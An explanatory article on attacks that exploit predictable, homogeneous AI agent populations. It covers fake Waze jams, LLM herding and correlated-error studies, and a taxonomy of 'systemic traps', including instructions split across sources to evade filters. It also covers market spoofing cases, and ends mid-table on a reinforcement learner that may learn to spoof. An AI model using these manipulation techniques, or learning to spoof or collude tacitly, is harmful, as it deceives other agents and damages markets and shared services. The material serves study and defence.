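# How attackers exploit the predictability of AI agent populations

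## What makes a population of AI agents exploitable

An AI agent is a program that reads inputs and acts on them for someone, whether it is a simple trading algorithm or a language model that browses the web, makes purchases or writes code. Many agents acting in the same environment form a population, even if they don't communicate. Because many of them run on the same few models and read the same sources, they tend to respond to a given input in the same way. An attacker who can predict that response and plant the input can manipulate many agents at once without breaking into any of them.

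The planted input is a shared signal, meaning something that many agents read at about the same time, such as a headline, an order book or a web page. The agents herd when the signal makes them all act the same way. An attacker wants to cause herding at a chosen time and place, but it also happens by accident. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions crawlers that were competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of the sites offline with traffic that looked like a deliberate attack.

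### Fake traffic jams

Waze, a navigation app with more than 50 million users in 2014, estimates congestion from the positions and speeds that its users' phones report, and steers drivers around the jams it finds. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) tried to create a fake jam by running copies of the app on emulated phones and feeding them false GPS positions that simulated driving around the Technion campus in Haifa.

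Most of the team's attempts to fake a traffic jam on Waze failed. Bots parked on the road had no effect, perhaps because Waze classified them as users who had opened the app but not yet set off. Bots that slowed to 15, then 8, then 2 km/h had no effect either. The team concluded that Waze compares a road's current speed with earlier speeds on the same road, and a campus road is always slow. So the bots drove at 70 km/h for 20 minutes, then slowed down. Fifteen bots were enough to make the map show a jam moving at 8 km/h and to change the recommended route from a 1.5 km route taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km route taking 4 minutes. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the bots stopped.

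Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, worked out more of the rule. On a road with no other Waze users, a single slow virtual car always created a jam. The threshold depended on the speed limit: 40 mph on a highway, 20 on a local road, 15 on a residential street. Where real drivers report normal speeds, the fakes have to outvote them. By sending slow and fast virtual cars past the same point, the team inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group:

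displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) / number of cars

If three cars travel at 30 mph and two at 65, their plain average speed is 44 mph, which is above the highway threshold for a jam. The inferred rule gives 35.6 mph, which is low enough to count as a jam. In one test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes despite the presence of two fast ones.

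Neither team diverted a crowd of real drivers. Ben Sinai and colleagues chose a fairly closed campus to limit the effect on other people. Wang and colleagues used empty rural roads, usually between 3 and 5 in the morning, and stopped when a real user came near. Their experiments show that a few fake vehicles can change the route the app recommends. The evidence that this could lead to gridlock comes from a survey and a simulation. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* reports that a large share of surveyed drivers said they would change course after a false accident or traffic jam notice, and that such notices disrupted traffic across a city in simulations. It also reports that an attacker cannot expect to pick the most damaging set of locations, or even to come reliably close.

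Both Waze teams proposed defences against fake vehicles. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested that Waze verify phone numbers and compare each reported position with the cell tower carrying the signal. An attacker would then have to buy SIM cards and bring them near the target road. Wang and colleagues proposed that the service keep authenticated records of when two phones are physically close. Software phones cannot accumulate these records with real phones, so they end up in a cluster with few links to everyone else, which standard graph algorithms can detect. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in large simulations.

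### Predictable, alike and coupled

A false jam turns into a real one only if three conditions hold.

Each agent has to be predictable, meaning that an outsider can forecast how it will respond to a given input. The Technion team failed many times before they could forecast the app's behavior. After that, their method worked even when they dropped the random details that made their bots look human. An attacker can learn to forecast an agent by trial and error on a copy, without understanding why it behaves as it does. Copies of a public app or a commercial model are easy to get.

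The agents also have to respond alike. Researchers call this homogeneity, and it usually comes from a shared model, training data or instructions. It is separate from predictability. Agents that each follow a fixed, known rule can still respond differently from one another if their rules differ. Copies of one erratic program are homogeneous because they share the same tendencies, even though nobody can predict what any one copy will do next.

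Finally, the agents' actions have to be coupled, so that they affect a common outcome such as a price, a queue or a vote. For example, every diverted car makes the detour slower for the others. An attack on uncoupled agents can still do harm, but only in proportion to the number of victims. When agents are coupled, the harm can grow much faster than their number, because extra load has little effect on a road or a server until it is nearly full.

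In the El Farol problem from economics, people decide whether to go to a bar that they enjoy only when it is not too crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes the long-standing result that agents who reason in similar ways make correlated choices, so the bar swings between packed and empty.

Language models show the same weakness. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose every day between two identical roads. Each agent was a separate call to the same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. Travel time on a road was 20 + 80n/N minutes, where n is the number of agents on that road and N is the total, so trips took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. When a daily notice named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split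 almost evenly and averaged 64 minutes. When the notice included one more sentence, warning that many drivers would see it and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did, and the jam lasted all 100 rounds.

This experiment had no attacker, but it gives an idea of how much influence control over a broadcast can provide. Halfway through some runs, the researchers replaced the warning with plain travel times. In the next round, between 96% and 100% of the agents took the emptier road, which moved the traffic jam there. Others can also benefit when agents act alike. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their travel time averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the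 agents.

The effect varied with the model and the wording. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction without converging on one road, and agents running on the GPT model with reasoning switched on did not fully converge either. One of two rewordings of the warning caused a milder jam, with trips of 83 minutes. All-human groups stayed near balance with the original wording. An attacker would therefore have to test the exact phrase on the exact model, which takes few resources.

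### The arithmetic of a herd

Suppose that each of N agents takes some action with probability p0 in ordinary conditions and with probability p1 after reading a planted signal. The expected number of extra actions is

N(p1 − p0)

If the probability that each of 10,000 agents takes an action rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the expected number that take it rises from 1,000 to 6,000. If the action is a request to a service that can handle only 4,000 at a time, the service goes down.

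This holds whether or not the agents influence one another, because expected values add. It does assume that every agent responds by the same amount. If their responses differ, the total is the sum of the individual changes. If only a tenth of the agents react, the 5,000 falls to 500, and if some of those react in the opposite direction, it falls further. Homogeneity helps the attacker mainly because a signal tuned on one agent works on nearly all of them.

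Correlation affects something else, the spread around the expected total. Let r be the average correlation between the actions of two agents. It is 0 when one agent's choice carries no information about another's and 1 when the two always match. The variance of the total is then 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be for independent agents. Dividing N by that factor gives the effective number of independent agents:

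N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Statisticians call this the Kish effective sample size. As N grows the result levels off at 1/r, so beyond some point adding agents adds almost no independence. For 10,000 agents that each act with probability 0.60, the figures are these:

| Average correlation r | Effective number of agents | Standard deviation around the expected 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 492 |
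| 0.1 | 10 | 1,550 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3,464 |

A shared signal can produce such correlation on its own. Suppose the signal appears on half of all days, and each agent separately decides at random whether to act, with probability 0.60 when the signal is present and 0.10 when it is absent. Over many days, the correlation between any two agents is 0.27, which makes the 10,000 agents equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. Someone who tested the agents only on days without the signal would measure zero correlation and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

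Correlation between agents' decisions, beyond their common response to a signal, helps some attacks and hurts others. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 60% chance of acting on the signal. If they decide independently after reading it, the total will be within about 100 of 6,000 roughly 95% of the time. If a single random draw decides for all of them, all 10,000 act 60% of the time and none act 40% of the time. The expected total is 6,000 in both cases, but the correlation helps an attacker who needs 8,000 actions to break something and hurts one who needs a reliable 5,000 extra actions.

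### How alike the models are

Nobody has measured r for the agents now working in markets or shops. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake or give the same answer, which is a similar quantity.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often three competing commercial services all got the same case wrong. It used an audit from 2020 to 2022 that covered three tasks (reading emotions from faces, recognising spoken commands and judging the sentiment of a text) and eleven datasets. On one set of faces, the services had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 3.8% of the images, but they all failed on 15.2%. On one sentiment dataset, with error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%, independence predicts 0.3%, but all three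 failed on 6.5%. Shared failures were more common than independence predicts in all eleven datasets. Improvements to individual services did little to close this gap. When a service improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the gains it could have made.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison for language models. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, it considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where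 most questions have ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that competition between laboratories will not produce much variety by itself, since the laboratories all compete on accuracy.

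Others have since applied the effective-number formula to panels of "judges", language models that vote on which answer is right or better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items on whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6.

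The most recent models look even more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

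| Study | Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 families | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | about 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

These correlations are between mistakes on test questions, so using them in the herd calculation as if they described purchases or trades would be wrong. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

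Researchers dispute what such correlations mean. Two models may fail together because they resemble each other, or because some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards and estimated the difficulty of every question. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, because any question that all of them missed looked hard. It came back as they added more varied models. They conclude that every such measurement depends on the analyst's choice of baseline and of models to compare.

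Why every model gets an input wrong matters less to an attacker than to a scientist, because the attacker can use the input either way. The reason does matter to a defender, since a mixture of models offers no protection against inputs that are hard for all of them.

Agents often make choices with no right answer, such as which product to suggest or how to phrase a search. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how models respond to 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations. They ran more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%.

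Some of that similarity arises because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. They also reran the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, on 15 newer models. They disputed the earlier description of the answers as two clusters, but 80.5% of their 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

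*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single-word answers. It gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers, whereas 31% of American students in surveys named oak first. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". This is the cleanest evidence that models make similar choices, though giving a one-word reply is very different from making a purchase.

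Some of the smaller results in the census are directly relevant to attacks. Models' second choices were nearly as predictable as their first. When asked for a condiment, models that did not name ketchup named mustard 91% of the time. Asking for something unusual did little to make answers less predictable, since durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers to a request for an unusual fruit. Between July and early autumn of 2026, the answers of 41 models changed hardly more than they do between two halves of the same test, so an attacker who had recorded them in July could still have used them to predict answers in September.

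The convergence appears to arise mostly during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. Parikh tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at each stage of its training. It gave the field's most common answer 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 54% afterwards. Later stages changed this rate little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all, and even before fine-tuning it ranked the common answer above the alternatives in most categories.

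### Where models still differ

Models from different families tend to differ more than models from the same family, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as several of Google's Gemini models were with each other. Their data showed a clearer divide between frontier models and small open ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number from 1.88 to 3.83.

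Predictability also depends on the subject. When asked for a virtue, the models in the one-word census named honesty only 23% of the time, and their answers for a country or a smell varied almost as much. Parikh also scored each model by how unlikely its answers were given the other models' answers, measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. The scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Reasoning made the answers more conventional. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without.

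Some of this variety would not hinder an attacker. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. Its answers differ from most models' but are predictable, so an attacker would need a second signal for it and could write one. Phi-4 and the lightly trained community models get most of their variety from random sampling, and much of that disappears when the operator makes the model always pick its most likely answer.

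A mixed population does not always cope better with a scarce resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents running very small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, a mix of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest baseline, in which agents flipped independent coins weighted to match the available capacity. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all. With more capacity, the mix did better and overload fell close to zero. A real fleet of identical agents would not behave like the baseline unless someone built the randomness in.

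### Systemic traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a paper that Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026 (abstract 6372438), lists ways to turn these conditions into an attack. It sorts attacks on agents into six classes by target. Five classes target a single agent or the person supervising it. The sixth, systemic traps, targets the population and has five types.

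In a congestion trap, an attacker advertises something desirable and limited, such as an empty road or an underpriced share, so that similar agents all go for it at once. The paper's examples are a headline that makes financial agents sell at the same time, and a rich data source that attracts so many scraping programs that it collapses. Ezaki and colleagues' road game has the same structure, except that a warning caused the crowding.

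In an interdependence cascade, one agent's action changes the environment, other agents treat the change as a new signal, and their reactions change the environment further. The attacker only has to trigger the first reaction, for example with a fabricated financial report. The paper models this on the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms amplified one large automated sale. Tight coupling matters more here than homogeneity, because agents with quite different rules can still trigger one another.

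Tacit collusion needs a signal that agents can use to coordinate without exchanging messages. Earlier research has shown that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level this way. An attacker could supply the signal, for example by manipulating a public index of demand that all the sellers' agents watch. A more precise and frequent signal makes coordination easier. The collusion would also be hard to prove, since the sellers' agents don't contact each other.

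In a compositional fragment trap, an attacker splits a harmful instruction into innocent-looking pieces and places them in separate emails, web pages or calendar notes. Each agent passes on its piece without triggering a filter, and the system reassembles the instruction when it combines what its agents have read. The trap works because the agents pool what they find, so they don't need to be alike. Franklin and colleagues regard it as more hypothetical than the other traps, and their evidence concerns hidden triggers scattered across different parts of a single model's prompt.

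In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. The fake cars on Waze were Sybils, and so are the invented participants that have pushed groups of language-model agents towards a wrong consensus in experiments. The category fits a little awkwardly with the other four because it describes how an attacker manufactures a signal, not how the damage spreads. The two combine easily, as when fake cars create a false signal and real cars then crowd onto the detour and congest it.

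Most of this remains a forecast. Franklin and colleagues write that systemic traps are a more theoretical kind of attack, which they expect to emerge as economies of agents grow. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin was bolder on X, writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Even so, its statement that fake vehicles have herded drivers into gridlock on demand goes further than the Waze experiments described above, in which the researchers took care to keep real drivers out of the way. For language-model agents, the nearest thing to a working congestion trap is the two-road game that Ezaki and colleagues published six months later, along with some simulated markets of language-model traders. The road game used 50 copies of one small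 model, and one added sentence lengthened their average trip by half.

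## Fake orders and trading algorithms

Trading algorithms are the best-documented agents that outsiders can manipulate with false signals. Many watch the same exchanges and respond within milliseconds when the balance between buyers and sellers changes. Some also trade on news, which people can fake, but a trader can send a false signal more directly by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them. This practice is called spoofing, and US law has banned it since 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

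### How a false order moves a price

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller asks. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described the order book for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the US stock index, when it sued the London trader Navinder Sarao. According to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), traders can see the ten best prices on each side but only the total volume at each price, so they cannot tell one trader's huge order from many traders' small ones.

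Many traders compare the two sides to guess where the price will go next, and many have automated the comparison. A common measure is the order-book imbalance:

(buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

It runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers.

Suppose the best bid is $10.00, the best ask is $10.02 and the book holds 100 units on each side. The sell side includes 20 units that a spoofer has offered at $10.05 but could sell immediately for $10.00 each. The imbalance is 0. The spoofer then places buy orders for 400 units at $9.99, which raises the imbalance to (500 − 100) / (500 + 100) = 0.67. Algorithms that treat this as a sign of strong demand buy what is available at $10.02 and raise their own bids. When the price reaches $10.05, they buy the spoofer's 20 units. The spoofer cancels the buy orders, and the price tends to fall back. The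 spoofer has made an extra 5 cents a unit, or $1 in all, so the scheme needs large quantities or many repetitions to pay.

The spoofer also risks having to buy up to 400 unwanted units if someone sells into the false bids. Placing those bids at $9.99 gives some protection, because sellers will first use up the genuine bids at $10.00.

If an order book has V genuine units on each side and a spoofer adds F false units to one side, the size of the imbalance is F / (2V + F). In a book with 1,000 genuine units on each side, 400 false units would produce an imbalance of only 0.17, and the spoofer would need 4,000 to reach 0.67.

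Layering is spoofing with several false orders at successive prices. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe it as placing a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book to cause an unwarranted price change. The spoofer in the example could place 100 units at each of four prices from $9.99 down to $9.96. An algorithm that adds up the visible book would still calculate 0.67, but three quarters of the false volume would be at lower prices, where it is less likely to trade.

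### Coscia's decoys

In August 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia began using two programs he had commissioned to place fake orders. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) described one round in copper futures. Coscia offered a few contracts for sale at 32755, above the market price, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and he sold five contracts at 32755. He then reversed the scheme, bidding for five contracts at 32750 while offering 184 for sale at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts and his program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him the smallest price step the market allows on each of the five contracts. Over about ten weeks he repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

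Coscia needed no inside knowledge of the algorithms he was trading against. He testified that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, said Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Park understood the aim was to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small order had gone through.

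Some of the traders who reacted worked for sophisticated firms. A witness from Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with Coscia, one from Teza Technologies reported losing $10,000 in an hour, and one from XTX Markets said its losses were probably in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A jury convicted Coscia in 2015 and he received a three-year prison sentence, which the appeal court upheld. His lawyers had argued that the law was so vague that it invited arbitrary enforcement, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and no tangible evidence distinguished his intent from theirs. The court answered that the law applies only to traders who intend to cancel an order when they place it. Prosecutors inferred that intent from how differently Coscia treated his large and small orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders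 traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

### Sarao and the flash crash

Sarao kept his fake orders from being filled by placing them away from the best price, whereas Coscia had relied on speed. In June 2009 he asked for technical help modifying an off-the-shelf trading platform to add functions including "cancel if close". The resulting program usually placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, one price step apart, starting three or four steps above the best ask. When the market moved, the program moved all the orders together, so they stayed close enough for other traders to see but too far away to be likely to be filled. The price sank while the program ran and recovered after he switched it off, and he traded on the swings.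 The CFTC calculated that he made about $6.4 million on twelve sample days and about $40 million from E-mini trading over roughly five years.

One of the twelve days was 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. Sarao's program ran for more than four hours that day and changed its orders over 81,000 times. Shortly before the crash, those orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. Between 1:41 and 1:44 p.m. in Chicago the E-mini fell 3%, and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Major US share indices dropped 5% to 6% and recovered within minutes. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a civil settlement described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme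 imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash.

If the genuine orders were evenly balanced, fake orders making up 20% to 29% of the sell side would give an imbalance of only −0.11 to −0.17. But the distortion lasted for hours, and Sarao added to it by hand. According to the criminal complaint, as reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, he placed 135 sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts between 12:33 and 1:45 and cancelled 132 of them.

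The case that Sarao helped cause the crash is that his orders added to the imbalance, which contributed to a sudden shortage of willing buyers, which in turn contributed to the fall. Nobody has quantified his contribution at any of these steps. The timing also weakens the case. His program withdrew its orders at 1:40, a minute before the steep fall began, and on other days prices had typically recovered when he switched it off. He had used the same program on 4 and 5 May without causing a crash. The joint report that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission published in September 2010 emphasized one institution's automated program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts and did not mention Sarao. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) also notes that later analysis has cast doubt on his causal role. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that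 he helped weaken the market before something else set off the crash.

### Later cases

The largest spoofing settlement came in September 2020, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over years of false orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. Enforcement was lighter in a prominent case in September 2025, when the US Justice Department declined to prosecute Bank of America's securities arm over spoofing by former traders in Treasury markets, and the firm agreed to pay about $5.6 million.

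An attacker can also bait trading bots on a blockchain, where pending transactions are often visible before they take effect. Some bots look for a large pending purchase, buy the same asset just before it and sell just afterwards at the higher price. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with exploiting this strategy to take about $25 million from three traders on the Ethereum blockchain in about 12 seconds. According to the indictment, the brothers studied which transactions the bots would follow, then posted at least eight bait purchases of thinly traded tokens, and the bots bought ahead of them. The brothers then exploited a software flaw to see the batch of transactions early and replaced their purchases with sales, leaving the bots with tokens they could not resell. The bait worked much as a spoof order does, but the scheme also depended on the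 flaw. The defence argued that outwitting predatory bots was not fraud. The jury could not agree, so the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a second trial.

### Why traders keep reading the book

Wang and colleagues built a simulated market to test whether traders would stop relying on the order book if anyone could place fake orders in it. The market had one security, whose underlying value drifted around 100,000, and either 28 or 65 traders. Traders arrived at random times, and each got a noisy estimate of the value and placed an order to buy or sell one unit.

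Traders could follow either of two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders ignored the other orders in the book when forming their estimates. They set a price from their own estimate and a random profit margin, so a spoofer could not mislead them directly. "Heuristic belief learning" traders, or learners, also studied recent orders and trades. A learner that wanted to buy estimated the chance that a bid at price P would succeed as

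f(P) = A / (A + R)

where A counts the evidence in favour (bids at P or lower that traded, and offers to sell at P or lower) and R counts bids at P or higher that failed to trade. It then chose the price that maximised (value − P) × f(P), its expected gain.

The spoofer kept a false order for 200 units one step below the best bid. The genuine depth of the book averaged 12 units per side with 28 traders and 30 units per side with 65 traders. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how such an order misleads a learner. The false units never trade, so the learner counts them as failed bids. Suppose it had 6 pieces of evidence that a bid just below the false order would trade and 4 that it would fail. It would estimate the chance of a trade at 0.6. If it also counted all 200 false units as failures, its estimate would fall to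 6/210, or about 0.03. The learner would then bid higher because it expects a low bid to fail.

Wang and colleagues ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, with and without the spoofer but otherwise identical. Spoofing raised prices in every setting with learners, and by more with 28 traders than with 65. The increase tended to keep growing where learners were in the majority, because their higher bids reinforced one another's mistake. It tended to fade where traders who ignored the order book could partly correct that mistake.

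With 28 traders, learners as a group lost an average of 184 in surplus, the simulation's measure of gains from trade, while the others gained 19. With 65 traders, learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net losses of 165 and 198 were about 0.9% and 0.5% of the most that all traders together could have gained.

Spoofing added little to the spoofer's profit. In a separate experiment, the spoofer bought one unit, spoofed to raise the price and sold the unit. Its average profit was 206.1 with 28 traders, compared with 201.8 for the same trade without spoofing, and 50.5 with 65 traders, compared with 46.3. It would presumably have earned more by trading more units, but the experiment suggests that a manipulator can do damage out of proportion to its reward.

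Wang and colleagues then let the traders adapt and looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching to another strategy on the list. They tested nine environments, combining three sizes of shock to the security's value with three levels of noise in the traders' estimates. Spoofing usually reduced the share of learners but did not eliminate them, so the spoofer still had traders to exploit. Reading the book remains worthwhile even when some of it is false, because it contains so much useful information about what other traders know.

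The table gives total surplus for five of the environments, with the share of learners in brackets. Where an environment had several equilibria, the table shows the one with the highest surplus.

| Traders and environment | No spoofing | Spoofing | Learning not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, small shocks, medium noise | 18,189 (100%) | 18,040 (91%) | 16,914 |
| 65, medium shocks, medium noise | 42,807 (56%) | 42,624 (52%) | 39,622 |
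| 65, small shocks, high noise | 42,946 (94%) | 43,103 (74%) | 43,327 |
| 28, medium shocks, low noise | 17,947 (58%) | 16,774 (0%) | 16,693 |
| 65, large shocks, medium noise | 42,383 (37%) | 40,091 (0%) | 40,458 |

The top two rows are typical of markets where learners, the traders who learn from the order book, survive. Spoofing lowers surplus in these markets by less than 1%, while preventing anyone from learning from the book lowers it by 7% compared with the unspoofed market. The third row is an exception, because traders there did slightly better without learners, whether or not the market was spoofed. In the last two rows, spoofing drove the learners out and surplus fell by 5% to 7%, several times the loss from deceiving them. In these simulations, spoofing does the most harm when it makes the order book no longer worth learning from.

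These equilibria hold only for the eleven strategies on the list, and adding a cleverer strategy could mean they no longer hold. The model also assumes that the spoofer reacts instantly, so its false orders are never filled.

### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

Because a ban on reading the order book would usually do more harm than spoofing, Wang and colleagues looked for ways to keep most of the book's information available but make it harder to fake. They first had the exchange hide the best one, two or four price levels on each side. A spoofer then has to place its false orders further from the current price, where they have less influence, and can't easily see how many genuine orders are ahead of them.

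They tested this with 64 traders and a manipulator who could choose whether to spoof. The manipulator always spoofed when the whole order book was visible. When the shocks to the security's value were small, hiding one or two levels of the book stopped the spoofing entirely, and the traders' surplus rose from about 41,790 to 41,950. With medium shocks, hiding one level stopped spoofing in three of four equilibria. With large shocks, hiding even one level hurt the traders more than it helped them, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they appeared. Their surplus fell from about 41,710 to 41,590 in an equilibrium without spoofing, and to 41,190 in one where spoofing continued. When the exchange hid four levels in that market, no learners remained and surplus dropped to about 39,680.

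A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices by sending small test orders. Wang and colleagues found that this took several attempts at each step, and some test orders traded by accident. No setting of the method was reliably profitable. The researchers kept the number of hidden levels fixed because traders would struggle to verify that an exchange was varying it honestly.

Their other approach changes the learners rather than the exchange. Spoof orders do most harm just behind the best bid, but learners get most of their useful information from the best bid and best ask, so they can ignore the second price level without losing much of this information. When learners did this, the price distortion nearly vanished. The spoofer could move its orders to a deeper level, but they had less effect there. Once traders could choose which level to ignore, spoofing no longer significantly reduced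 their surplus.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a random amount to each learner's chosen price. This raised profits with and without a spoofer, mostly by getting trades done sooner, but it did not make the learners much harder to fool. Each learner's orders became less predictable, but the learners' beliefs about demand still moved together. Learners that added the random amount and also ignored a price level did well on both profit and resistance to spoofing.

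### Algorithms that learn to spoof

Coscia and Sarao intended to deceive, but Byrd asked whether an algorithm whose owner wants only profit could learn to spoof by itself. The experiment simulated a stock market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 "value" traders who bought and sold when the price moved away from their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from order-book imbalance.

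Byrd first added a hand-programmed spoofer and ran 1,160 simulated days. The ten traders that read the order book lost money, and both groups that ignored it gained. Byrd's explanation is that the readers had been exploiting the other traders and could no longer do so.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. It could buy at the market price, place bids slightly below the market, refresh or cancel them, sell what it held, or do nothing. Byrd trained it for ten market days and tested it on ten more. A neural network trained to recognize the hand-written spoofer's pattern of orders scored the learner's behavior from 0 to 1.

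| Trader under test | Its daily profit ($) | Typical book reader | Value trader | Random trader | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 517 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 | 0.000 |
| Learner that could not cancel orders | 405 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 48,627 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 | 0.842 |
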